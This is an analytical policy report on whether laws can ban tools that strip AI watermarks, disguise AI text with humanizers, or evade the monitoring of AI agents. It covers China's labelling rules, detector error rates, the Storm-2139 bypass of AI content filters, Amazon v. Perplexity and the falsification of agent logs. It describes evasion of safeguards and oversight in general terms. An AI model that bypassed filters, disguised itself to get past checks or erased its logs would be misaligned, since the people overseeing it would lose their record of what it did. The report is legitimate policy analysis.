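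| Action | Accounts penalised | Items removed | Products dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled content, February 2026 | 13,421 | Over 543,000 | No figure |
| AI abuses, phase one, April to July | Over 26,000 | Over 6 million | Over 14,000 sites, apps and agents; over 1,300 goods taken off sale |
| AI abuses, phase two, to 2 September | Over 49,000 | Over 5.6 million | Over 2,400 sites and apps |

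Neither Xinhua notice gives a separate figure for removal tools, although some of the 1,300 goods taken off sale may have been removers. Phase two focused on fake news, impersonation, violent content and harm to children, and none of the seven kinds of case the regulator publicised involved a removal service. Southern Metropolis Daily reports that the authorities had punished some sellers and tutorial writers by June, but it doesn't report how many were punished or how severe the penalties were.

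Chen Qiugu, a lawyer the newspaper consulted, said the sellers clearly break Article 10, which bans supplying tools for malicious label removal. Sellers who knew that customers were committing fraud or faking evidence could also, in serious cases, be guilty of assisting online crime. That knowledge would be hard to prove against someone who sells a ten-yuan program to strangers. The low prices suggest that sellers add little to cover the risk of getting caught.

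The ban seems to have changed how sellers advertise. Some present their tools as photo editors for removing duplicates, and many listings carry only a blurry screenshot or a few words on a plain background. But buyers still need to find the listings, and marketplaces can search for the same words buyers use. A determined regulator could shrink advertised services more easily than any other part of the trade.

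The Oxford China Policy Lab reviewed the first ten months of the labelling rules and found paid removal services on Taobao, a large shopping site, and free removal programs on GitHub. Some AI companies also offered watermark-removal features that could remove their own visible labels. Dreamina charges a subscription for output without a visible label, so a cheap remover is partly a way for its users to avoid paying. Dreamina's owner, ByteDance, also runs Seedance 2.0, a video service for customers abroad. It adds no watermark by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN.

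According to the review, regulators tolerate some evasion and use repeated campaigns to limit it. They have little choice, given the volume of content. One campaign cleared 960,000 items in two months, while people in China upload more than 130 million videos a day. In early June, the review still found many obviously AI-generated videos without labels on WeChat and Rednote, two popular social platforms.

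Creators whose work is wrongly labelled as AI-generated add to the demand for removers. Writers on Rednote and Weibo complain that platforms have mislabelled their work, and some digital artists broadcast themselves drawing to prove that they work by hand. The review argues that such mistakes push people towards evasion tools, which then make detection less accurate. It relies on complaints rather than a count, so nobody knows what share of the removers' customers these creators make up.

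A ban would be harder to enforce against GitHub than against Taobao because GitHub is an American company, and US law doesn't forbid the programs. GitHub could choose to remove them, as it removed thousands of copies of Yuzu after one notice from Nintendo. But Meyer's remover had thousands of forks (copies that other programmers can change and publish), according to Gizmodo's *People Are Rushing to Find Ways to Remove Claude’s AI Text Watermark*. Even if GitHub deleted them all, somebody could write another remover in an afternoon.

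### How well the marks hold up

Images have more room for a hidden mark than text does. Goedecke (2026) explains in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* that digital images are full of noise the eye can't see, whereas readers can see every word. Goedecke also argues that marking text must damage it, but Google's test on nearly 20 million Gemini responses doesn't support that claim.

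Goedecke's view on removal is better supported. Thibaud Gloaguen, who studies AI security at ETH Zurich, told Business Insider that "there will always be ways to remove the watermark". Anthropic says that a completely rewritten text is arguably no longer AI-generated. That is reasonable if a person rewrote it, but a text rewritten by another model is still AI-generated, even though the watermark is gone.

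Watermarks in pictures can also be removed, despite the extra room pictures have for them. Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner, computer scientists at the University of Waterloo in Canada, built a program that strips invisible watermarks from AI-generated images, Malwarebytes reports. It works against several watermarking methods, according to *UnMarker*, a United Nations University article. Visible logos are even easier to remove. For *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web*, 404 Media tested three websites that promised to remove the logo from Sora 2 videos, and all three did.

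Once a watermark is gone, platforms have to judge from the image itself whether AI made or altered it. The Oxford China Policy Lab cites research in which commercial detectors recognised 91% of wholly AI-generated images but only 55% of real photographs that AI had partly altered. Detectors trained on one image generator can lose up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on newer ones.

People can also avoid the watermark by choosing a model that doesn't add one, which a ban on removers would not prevent. In August, OpenAI was marking images and audio but described marks on text as a goal, according to The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026). Anyone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer can leave the watermark out.

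Violations of a ban on the act of removal would also be hard to prove, because a detector can't distinguish text that has lost its watermark from text that never had one. A prosecutor would need other evidence, such as a receipt for the tool or a copy of the original. Metadata can be more helpful, because China's technical standard reserves space in it for security features that would reveal tampering, though each platform can choose whether to use them.

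### Who gets to use the detector

A public detector would help editors check suspicious articles, but it would also let the maker of a remover test the program and keep changing it until the detector no longer flagged the text. Konrad Kollnig, who teaches law and technology at Maastricht University, warned Business Insider that publishing a detection tool would help people build removers.

Keeping the watermark detector private makes removers harder to trust. Their makers can't test them against the detector, customers can't compare products, and a fraud can sell a program that does nothing. Cautious users may rewrite far more than they need to. Secrecy doesn't stop someone who is prepared to replace every word, since a complete rewrite removes the watermark without any need for testing.

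The EU code lets companies restrict access to text detectors, so Anthropic can limit its detector to approved groups such as regulators, researchers and schools. Edwards quotes the code as encouraging precautions such as rate limits, which cap how many checks a user can make to slow trial and error. Checking signed metadata doesn't need the same secrecy, because anyone with compatible software can already read the record.

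California made the opposite choice for pictures, video and sound. It requires large providers to offer the public a free detection tool, so a forger can test a doctored picture as easily as a journalist can.

Restricting access to the detector can also hurt the people being checked. A school can apply to check a student's essay, but the student isn't on Anthropic's list and can't run the same check before handing it in. The investor Bill Gurley objected that a company becomes "judge, jury, and prosecutor" if only it can read the mark. The EU's list of eligible groups partly answers this objection, but those groups still need to know how often the detector is wrong. The Next Web noted in August that Anthropic had published no rates for false positives or missed marks, and Anthropic's help page still gave none in December.

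### Lawful reasons to remove a mark

Signed metadata can identify the person who made a file, even if no AI was involved. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) retells a scenario from WITNESS, a human rights group that generally supports AI transparency rules. A documentary maker's editing software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the option to turn this off is in a menu she has never opened. When she films a confrontation between managers and workers and tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, the file contains her name.

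The scenario is a warning rather than a documented case, but the danger is plausible, and a metadata remover would have protected her. A ban on tools that remove any record of origin would make such a program riskier to offer.

The same argument is much weaker for Claude's text watermark, which Anthropic says can't be traced to a person, an organisation or a chat. It is stronger in China, where labels include a reference number and providers must share labelling information with the authorities. Yu lists "who generated it" among the questions that labelling helps to answer. A government critic might remove a label for self-protection, and the only possible defence would be that this wasn't done "maliciously", the word used in Article 10.

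People who use AI to polish their own work also want the watermark removed, because it can mislead readers about who did the work. Mike Masnick of Techdirt expects people who dislike all AI use to treat the watermark as proof of cheating. He worries particularly about non-native English speakers and some disabled people, who rely on these tools for legitimate help. Axios noted that companies could end up with an AI signature on press releases their own staff drafted.

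Anthropic's watermark doesn't follow the EU's exception for standard editing, because a mark applied by the model can't separate corrections from whole drafts. This complaint is strongest for translations and heavy edits, which carry much more of the watermark's pattern than a few corrected commas do.

Researchers need to try removing watermarks to find out how robust the marks are. The Waterloo team published its program openly, and according to the United Nations University article, this helps others understand the weaknesses and build better defences. Kassis has criticised the industry for rushing out new tools before thinking about security. EU law requires marks to be robust, and regulators can hardly judge that if nobody is allowed to attack them. But people with no interest in research can use the published program too. A ban without a research exception would put Kassis and Hengartner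 in much the same position as Edward Felten, whose team withdrew its paper on music watermarks in 2001 after a legal threat.

Anthropic's usage policy forbids people to pass off the model's output as human-made, so a student who strips the watermark from an essay and submits it could break the policy. Kollnig thinks neither the company's terms nor the AI Act stops anyone from making or sharing a remover, though Edwards is less sure about the terms.

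### How much a weak mark is worth

Edwards expects the watermark to remain useful in ordinary life because "most non-nerdy or non-criminal people don't engage with dodgy off-site apps". Removing a mark takes some effort, and most people who ask Claude for a recipe or a summary have no reason to hide that they used it.

China's limited early figures are consistent with this. In the first four months after the rules began, according to Yu, the main AI services labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content, and the main social platforms put notices on more than 220 million. In a survey one month in, 76.4% of respondents had noticed more labels and 60% thought they helped. The labelling figures don't show how many labels survived, and the survey came from the committee responsible for China's cybersecurity standards.

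For some purposes, it hardly matters that determined people can remove a watermark. The developer Donn Felker pointed out that watermarks help AI companies avoid training new models on the output of old ones. A filter that caught most of that output would be useful even if it missed the text that someone had deliberately removed the watermark from.

Preventing deception is harder. The European Commission's reasons for marking AI content include fraud, impersonation and misleading consumers, and the people who do those things have the most to gain from a remover. A customer who fakes a photograph of damaged goods to claim a refund, for example, can easily recover the ten yuan the remover cost. Marking may even help people who deceive others, because viewers who get used to seeing labels on AI pictures may be more inclined to believe a picture without one. Ziv (2026) argues in *Why AI Watermarks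 and Detectors Could Backfire* that marks and detectors can create false confidence in content that seems genuine.

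## Should tools that disguise AI-written text be banned?

A watermark remover is useful only on text from a model that adds a watermark, but people can use a humanizer on any model's output or on their own writing.

### The market for humanizers

Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection software to schools, keeps a list of 150 "humanizers", tools that rewrite text to get past detectors, with subscriptions costing up to $50. That count comes from *To avoid accusations of AI cheating, college students are turning to AI*, NBC News Clone's rewrite of an NBC News report. Joseph Thibault, who runs an academic integrity software company, tracked 43 humanizers and found that their websites had 33.9 million visits in October 2025. Many visitors may have tried several free tools without paying for any.

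Sellers of these tools advertise on TikTok and YouTube, often promising students they won't get caught, according to The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. A tech influencer with 6.5 million followers had called himself a paid partner of one app, Grubby AI, but later demonstrated it in a video with no advertising label.

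Some apps include an "autotyper", which enters text into a document at human speed, with fake typos and corrections, so that the version history looks like normal writing. Reporters traced one autotyper, Typeflo, to a professor at Emory University, who said his teenage son had developed and marketed it. The app disappeared after the reporters contacted him.

Larger companies sell tools for checking whether students used AI and tools for hiding it. Quillbot makes a detector and a humanizer. Grammarly offers professors a tool for checking how a student wrote a document. It also offers students tools that generate text, humanize it and replace phrases that might set off a detector. George Cusack, who directs AI academic initiatives at Carleton College, finds apps sold openly for cheating "less problematic than the ones marketed as 'help.'"

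Humanizers are aimed mainly at students. *DAMAGE* (2025), a paper from the detector company Pangram, examined 19 of them and found that some also courted marketers who want their web pages to rank well in search results. Johnston (2026) reported for NPR, in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, that magazine editors now run submissions through detectors too, and that some writers say they were falsely accused of using AI.

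About two-thirds of American students regularly use AI for schoolwork, and in one large study about 9% admitted to outright cheating. The Star also reports that honest students often pay $10 to $20 a month for premium tools because detectors sometimes flag legitimate work. No survey seems to have measured what share of humanizer customers wrote their own text.

Brittany Carr, a student at Liberty University, got failing grades on three assignments after a detector flagged them, although she could show her revision history and had first written one of them by hand. She then began running everything through Grammarly's detector and changing whatever it highlighted. Aldan Creo, a graduate student in San Diego who studies AI detection, sometimes leaves in spelling mistakes to avoid being flagged. A ban on humanizers wouldn't affect either of them, because both make the changes themselves.

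### How often detectors flag human writing

The best-known evidence against detectors comes from a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues. They tested seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English test, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. According to the summary in *Different Time, Different Language* (2026), which revisits the question with Czech texts, the detectors flagged an average of 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, and about a fifth were flagged by all seven. The detectors made almost no mistakes on the American essays.

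Liang's explanation was that many detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the wording is. Someone with a limited English vocabulary tends to write more predictably, as language models do. Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), reports that the detectors flagged far fewer of the essays as AI-written after ChatGPT had enriched their vocabulary.

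The main commercial detectors now do much better than the 61% figure, which people still quote as if it described today's products. *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) quoted it this way in November, citing an August blog post, *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026).

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three of the detectors on news, blogs, novels, reviews and résumés from before 2020. Epoch AI, a research group, tested their June 2026 versions on passages by established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used abstracts of published research papers, and *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used a public collection of human writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and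 Goel, 2026) used applications to an American master's program, including three years of essays from before ChatGPT.

| Test | Human writing | Pangram: wrongly flagged | GPTZero: wrongly flagged | Originality.ai: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts from 2013–15 | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
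| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 texts | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| Isley and colleagues | Applicants before ChatGPT, about five essays each | 0.3% of applicants | 0.8% of applicants | Not tested |

The admissions essays are the best test of the five, because detector companies may have trained on the public texts but are unlikely to have seen private applications. However, the low error rates depend on counting only GPTZero's high-confidence "AI" verdicts, as Isley and colleagues did. When they also counted less confident verdicts and those of "mixed" authorship, the error rate per essay rose about tenfold.

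They found no higher error rate for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test. But if about half of the 7,462 applications came before ChatGPT, a 0.8% error rate means only about 30 people, too few to rule out a modest gap. These applicants also wrote well enough to apply to a competitive program. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin has said its own detector showed a gap only in texts under 300 words. The paper raises a similar worry about autistic writers, though the evidence so far is anecdotal.

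Free detectors can be very inaccurate. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English writers. The share of pre-ChatGPT manuscripts wrongly flagged as AI-written ranged from 0% to 100% across detectors. Professional editing by a native speaker raised some detectors' scores and lowered others'. A student who doesn't know which detector a teacher uses can't know how reliable it is.

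Even a detector with a low error rate can also cause problems for second-language writers, because it can correctly detect that AI reworded a text without showing whether the student broke a rule. As a stand-in for permitted help, Karr and colleagues had a language model improve the prose of human-written abstracts. The comparison is a little loose, since the model could rewrite freely and was not limited to correcting grammar. Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones after this editing, and GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%.

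### How well detectors catch humanized text

When Jabarian and Imas put AI-written passages through the humanizer StealthGPT, GPTZero missed about half of them or more in most categories, while Pangram never missed more than 5%. Karr and colleagues used a different humanizer, Undetectable AI, and both detectors missed at least 96% of the AI-written abstracts.

The ranking of humanizers had changed again by October 2026. A public leaderboard runs the same AI-written texts through 11 commercial humanizers each month and scores the results with seven commercial detectors. Undetectable AI did worst that month. On average, the detectors rated its output 13% likely to be human, compared with 96% for the best tool, WriteHuman. The texts and detectors differed from those in the earlier tests, so we can't tell whether detectors had caught up with Undetectable AI or the tool had worked better on abstracts.

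The leaderboard figures come from *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026), which also tested whether the tools kept facts intact. Each tool changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the 20 source texts that contained such details. When quoted phrases were excluded, 10 of the 11 tools still altered a number or name in at least a fifth of the texts that had one. A wrong date or an altered quotation is better evidence than a detector's score because a teacher can look it up.

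Turnitin updated its software in August 2025 to catch humanized text. In *Detecting AI Humanized Text*, a post on GPTZero's website, Thomas calls GPTZero the best detector for the job, but its results in the two independent tests cast doubt on that claim. Pangram, more candidly, says it has internal models that spot humanized text almost perfectly but doesn't release them because they wrongly flag more human writing. Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off. One AI model they tried caught 57% of the text from a free humanizer when they allowed it to flag 5% of human writing, a false positive rate far too high for a university.

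### The Workado case

A school that buys a detector usually relies on the seller's accuracy figures. Workado advertised its AI Content Detector as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that the model was trained only to classify academic writing, although Workado sold it to people checking ordinary web content. Independent testing put its accuracy on general text at 53%, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Reaches Settlement Over Generative AI Detection Claims*. According to Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* (2025), the FTC also alleged that Workado neither built the model nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted.

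According to the FTC, the final order in its settlement with Workado, issued in August 2025, bars the company from making claims about a detector's effectiveness without reliable evidence. The order also requires Workado to keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement.

The same law on deceptive advertising could apply to a humanizer that falsely promises to beat every detector. Such a case would be odd because many of the misled customers would have wanted the tool to deceive a teacher. The law would not stop the sale of a humanizer that worked as advertised.

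### What humanizers do to an accusation

Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 200. Its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the other 800. The university makes 180 correct accusations and 8 false ones, so about 4% of its accusations are false.

If humanizers cut the catch rate to 50%, the university catches 100 cheats, misses 100, and still wrongly accuses 8 honest students. The share of accusations that are wrong rises to about 7%. Honest students are no more likely to be accused than before, but each accusation is weaker evidence of cheating. At a catch rate of 4%, the highest that Karr and colleagues measured for humanized text, the university would accuse 8 cheats and 8 honest students.

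A stricter setting might restore the 90% catch rate, but if it also raised the share of human essays wrongly flagged to 5%, the university would accuse 40 honest students, and 18% of its accusations would be wrong. A detector that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of human essays would help more, because it would accuse about one honest student, even if humanizers hid half of the AI-written work.

The share of wrong accusations also depends on how common cheating is. If AI wrote only 20 of the 1,000 essays, the original detector would catch 18 of them and wrongly flag about 10 others, so more than a third of its accusations would be wrong. Northern Illinois University calculates that even a 1% error rate would produce 223,500 false flags if every first-year student in the United States wrote ten essays unaided.

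A university that punishes students on the score alone therefore knows that some of them are innocent but can't tell which. The students can't rebut the score either, because, unlike a plagiarism report, it doesn't point to a copied source. Turnitin itself says schools should not use its result as "the sole basis for adverse actions against a student", according to NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025).

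A detector score can reasonably prompt a teacher to ask for drafts or talk to the student. Autotypers have made version histories easier to fake, so a conversation about the essay is probably the better check, though it takes time that many teachers don't have.

### Bans on selling essays

Australia, England and Ireland have banned the sale of essays that students hand in as their own. These laws are the closest precedent for a ban on humanizers because they punish the supplier and leave universities to discipline the student.

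Since 2020, anyone who commercially provides an academic cheating service in Australia has faced up to two years in prison and a fine of up to A$111,000, according to Newcastle Weekly's *Court orders block to academic cheating service*. A separate rule bans advertising such a service to students. England's Skills and Post-16 Education Act 2022 makes it an offence, punishable by a fine, to complete an assignment for a student for money, or to arrange or advertise this. Ireland passed a similar law in 2019. There seem to have been few, if any, criminal prosecutions in the three countries.

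Australian lawmakers expected trouble prosecuting sellers abroad, so they let courts order internet providers to block their websites, as MinterEllison's *The fight for academic integrity* explains. The first case involved a site whose stated headquarters were in India. After the regulator, TEQSA, warned the operators of Assignmenthelp4you.com, the site came down, but the nearly identical Assignmenthelp2u.com soon replaced it. TEQSA then asked the Federal Court for an order against 51 internet providers, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Stop that site!*. The judge had both addresses blocked.

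In August 2022 TEQSA began blocking cheating sites through agreements with the major internet providers. The first 40 had received about 450,000 visits a month, according to SBS News' *Academic cheating crackdown*. TEQSA's *Websites blocked to protect students and academic integrity* puts the later total at 475. The regulator also gets social networks to remove posts and profiles that advertise cheating, according to its *Websites blocked to protect the integrity of higher education*. This is all fairly cheap, as Information Age's *Australians blocked from cheating sites* put TEQSA's budget for tackling cheating services at about A$660,000 a year.

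Australian traffic to illegal cheating sites from September to November 2022 was half what it had been in the same months of 2021. ChatGPT can't explain the drop, because OpenAI released it on the last day of that period. But the figures could miss students who used a VPN, and the return to classrooms after the pandemic may have reduced demand. The drop is decent evidence that blocking the sites made essays harder to buy, but not that fewer students cheated. Later figures would be harder to interpret, since students could get an essay from a chatbot for free.

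### Would an essay ban work for humanizers?

An essay seller usually knows that the customer is a student, because the order includes the question and the deadline. A humanizer receives only a block of text, which could be coursework, a product description or a cover letter.

Defining the offence is harder. England's law covers completing all or part of an assignment in such a way that the student can't reasonably be said to have done it personally. If AI wrote the essay, that was already true before the student used a humanizer. A court that read the law broadly enough to cover the humanizer would have trouble explaining why it didn't also cover the chatbot. A rule based on what the software does would also cover ordinary paraphrasers, which can do the same rewriting.

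Blocking would work against subscription websites, at least until they moved to a new address. It would not stop anyone from running the free, downloadable humanizer that Wang and colleagues tested. Some students wouldn't need a humanizer. When Epoch AI had language models imitate particular authors, the three commercial detectors missed 10% to 18% of the imitations.

The ban on advertising would transfer best. Ads that promise students they can hand in ChatGPT's work without getting caught are easy to find, have little innocent purpose, and often come from influencers or companies with reputations to protect. Publicity alone has had some effect. Typeflo closed, and the AI company Perplexity told the New York Times it had cut ties with an advertising agency after videos promoted its browser as a way to get out of writing a lab report.

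Sellers would respond to an advertising ban by hinting at what their tools do. Grammarly already invites people in one post to "spot AI phrasing and choose edits that feel true to you", which no sensible advertising rule could forbid. In the United States, the ban would also have to respect the constitutional protection for truthful advertising of lawful services. Even so, it may keep some students from looking for a safe way to cheat, because they would never see a video promising one.

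### A right to evade an unreliable test?

People who wrote their own work can object that a ban would punish them for somebody else's faulty software. A student who rewords an honest essay to avoid a false flag isn't deceiving anyone about who wrote it. Even after Carr showed her evidence, the university told her to take a class on writing with integrity and sign an apology.

The low error rates of the best detectors weaken this objection but don't defeat it, because students don't choose the detector or its settings, and they can lose a grade or a place at university over one false accusation.

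A humanizer is a poor defence against a false accusation, though. It usually rewrites the text with AI, so an honest student who uses one hands in an AI-rewritten essay, which may contain wrong facts and may break the rule they were accused of breaking. Saving drafts is a safer defence. Humanizers also help cheats escape detection, which makes the remaining accusations less reliable.

The objection is a good argument against banning the possession or use of humanizers, and against treating their use as proof of cheating. It doesn't justify advertising them to students as a way to cheat. Universities could remove much of the honest demand for humanizers, without a new law, by refusing to punish anyone on a detector's score alone.

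## Could a ban reach tools that defeat the monitoring of AI agents?

The developer of an AI agent's model, the organisation that runs the agent and the websites it visits may all monitor what it does. The law treats evasion very differently depending on whose monitoring is evaded.

### The Storm-2139 case

AI companies screen requests, refuse some and close the accounts of users who break the rules. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia for allegedly getting around these checks. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139.

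Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a small supply chain in which some members wrote tools for bypassing AI safeguards, others modified and sold them, and buyers used them to make forbidden images, often sexual images of celebrities. The group got into the AI services with login details that the services' paying customers had left exposed online.

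In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. Three of the customers it was suing, whom it had not named, did not seem to have made anything that broke its rules.

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims. One is under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against accessing computers without authorisation. Two are under section 1201, the law on digital locks, one for breaking a lock and the other for supplying the means. Microsoft argued that its service software, including the content filters, was a copyrighted work and that its system of customer keys was the lock. It alleged at least 2,500 violations under each section 1201 claim, which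 would come to between $500,000 and $6.25 million in damages. The other claims concern racketeering, trademarks, trespass and interference with customers' contracts.

The trademark claim is odd because it depends on an AI mark, the C2PA metadata that named Microsoft in images from the service. Microsoft said this metadata could make people think it endorsed the images. But the complaint also says the group's system could strip the metadata and substitute its own.

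The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. Members began blaming one another, some in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. The company said it was preparing to refer people to the police in several countries. Microsoft's later summary, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, reports the seizure but no judgment or sentence. It does mention prison terms in Egypt, but those were for people in a separate case who sold phishing kits.

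Cancelling the stolen keys may have helped as much as the lawsuit did. According to the complaint, the defendants would have kept using the keys beyond September 2024, three months before Microsoft sued, if the company hadn't replaced them.

The stolen keys also made this case easier than most. US law forbids trafficking in passwords with intent to defraud, whether or not anyone tampers with a safeguard. If a seller's customers all used their own paid accounts, the seller would be harder to sue for hacking, and Microsoft would have to rely more on its untested argument that a content filter is part of a digital lock.

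### Resold and disguised accounts

People can hide from an AI company without stolen keys, by opening accounts under false names or buying access from a reseller.

In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Their alleged purpose was distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output. Anthropic also said that one network reselling access had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixing distillation traffic with other customers' requests.

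On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, as Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and the advisory didn't change that, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms. A company that sells disguised access for distillation may therefore be breaking only a contract, unless it also uses stolen credentials or commits fraud.

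A ban on supplying disguised access would need an exception for lawful resellers, and whether the AI company consented would be a more useful test than whether the user is hidden. Cloud companies sell other firms' models by agreement. DuckDuckGo, a search company that promotes privacy, passes its users' questions to several AI companies without revealing the users' internet addresses. As with disguised access, the AI companies can't see who is asking, but they agreed to the arrangement.

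Such a ban might be easier to enforce than one on watermark removers. A remover keeps working on the buyer's computer after its maker shuts down, but a disguised account works only until the AI company finds it, so customers have to keep going back to the seller. In a similar case in 2023, Microsoft seized the infrastructure of Storm-1152, a group in Vietnam that had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts. Microsoft says fraudulent sign-ups then fell by about 60%, but it doesn't say how long the fall lasted. These were also ordinary accounts, not access to AI models.

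### Amazon v. Perplexity

Comet is a web browser from Perplexity with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to give the assistant an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026). Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025.

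Perplexity called the suit an attempt to suppress a competitor that undermined Amazon's advertising. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). She relied on a 2016 ruling against Power Ventures, which had kept accessing Facebook with users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit put her order on hold during the appeal.

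On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. The CFAA punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the judges decided that the shopper, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon. They wrote that the assistant was "a tool, not a person". They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary people who use agents into criminals.

The ruling is narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents. They didn't decide whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, and a footnote confirms that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms for users.

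This leaves the agent's supplier better protected than its customers, at least under the CFAA. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue the shoppers. He also expects courts to look more closely at how much a supplier does to help. Ticketmaster won in 2007 against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy in bulk, and Goldman wonders whether Amazon could likewise win on a different legal theory.

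Amazon is trying to block Perplexity through the courts. An appeals court rejected another of its requests on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the court. It had also begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) notes that both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law.

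Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself, but it evidently found a way to recognise the agent and show its users a warning. A website with enough money may be able to protect itself without a tool ban, though a small shop might not.

### Bot checks as digital locks

Section 1201 could already ban tools that evade bot detection, but only if the detection protects copyrighted works. Two cases against SerpApi, a Texas company that sells data from Google's search results, are testing this. Google introduced SearchGuard in January 2025 to keep automated visitors out of its results. Google and Reddit both accuse SerpApi of getting past SearchGuard by making its software's requests look human.

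Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's case on 20 July 2026. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* gives two reasons. Some results pages contain no copyrighted material for SearchGuard to protect. Others include copyrighted pictures, but Google hadn't shown that the pictures' owners had authorised SearchGuard to protect them. However, the judge accepted that Google had adequately alleged circumvention, and that a supplier can be liable without selling the technology.

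She let Google try again on the second point, and Google filed an amended complaint. On 24 August, SerpApi (2026) asked the court to dismiss the amended complaint too, and a hearing was due on 29 September 2026.

Reddit did better in New York, where the judge allowed most of its section 1201 claims to continue against both SerpApi, which supplied the tool, and Perplexity, which allegedly used it to collect Reddit posts. The defendants argued that SearchGuard couldn't be controlling access to pages that any human could read. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the judge compared SearchGuard to a door that recognises faces and opens only for residents. Reddit had also described the terms of its agreement with Google, whereas Google's own claim had failed because it lacked this kind of detail.

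Neither ruling decided what SerpApi did, because judges at this stage take the plaintiff's allegations as true. If Reddit's theory holds, a company with a lot of copyrighted text on its site could sue the maker of an agent that disguises itself as a person. A bank would have more trouble using section 1201 to protect its customers' account pages, although hacking and fraud laws might help.

Congress wrote a rule for concert tickets that doesn't depend on copyright. The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 forbids getting around the controls that ticket sites use to enforce purchase limits, and selling tickets obtained that way. It doesn't ban selling software that gets around the controls. The FTC brought its first cases under the act only in 2021, against three ticket brokers. Congress evidently was able to define the harmful act for one kind of sale, but a general ban on undeclared agents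 would be a much larger step, since it would also affect someone whose assistant compares prices for them.

### Logs and reviewers inside an organisation

If an agent deletes a customer's file or makes an unauthorised payment, the organisation's own logs may be the only way to find out why.

The EU's AI Act will require such records for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. These systems must be able to log events automatically, and the companies that provide or use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed most of them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. An agent that writes code or books travel usually isn't high-risk, so many organisations won't have to keep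 these logs even then.

The Act doesn't forbid anyone to make or sell a tool that deletes or falsifies the logs, but a company that used one could break its own record-keeping duty. In the United States, section 1519 could apply to someone who falsified an agent's log to obstruct a federal investigation, whatever tool they used. China's draft cybercrime law comes closest to a tool ban, because the authorities could list tools that can evade regulatory systems.

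Tool bans exist for some other records. US law, for example, forbids advertising, selling or installing a device that makes a car's odometer show the wrong mileage. That ban is easy to justify because an honest driver has no use for such a device. Deleting logs, by contrast, is routine. Engineers remove passwords that programs log by accident, and European privacy law forbids companies to keep personal data longer than they need it.

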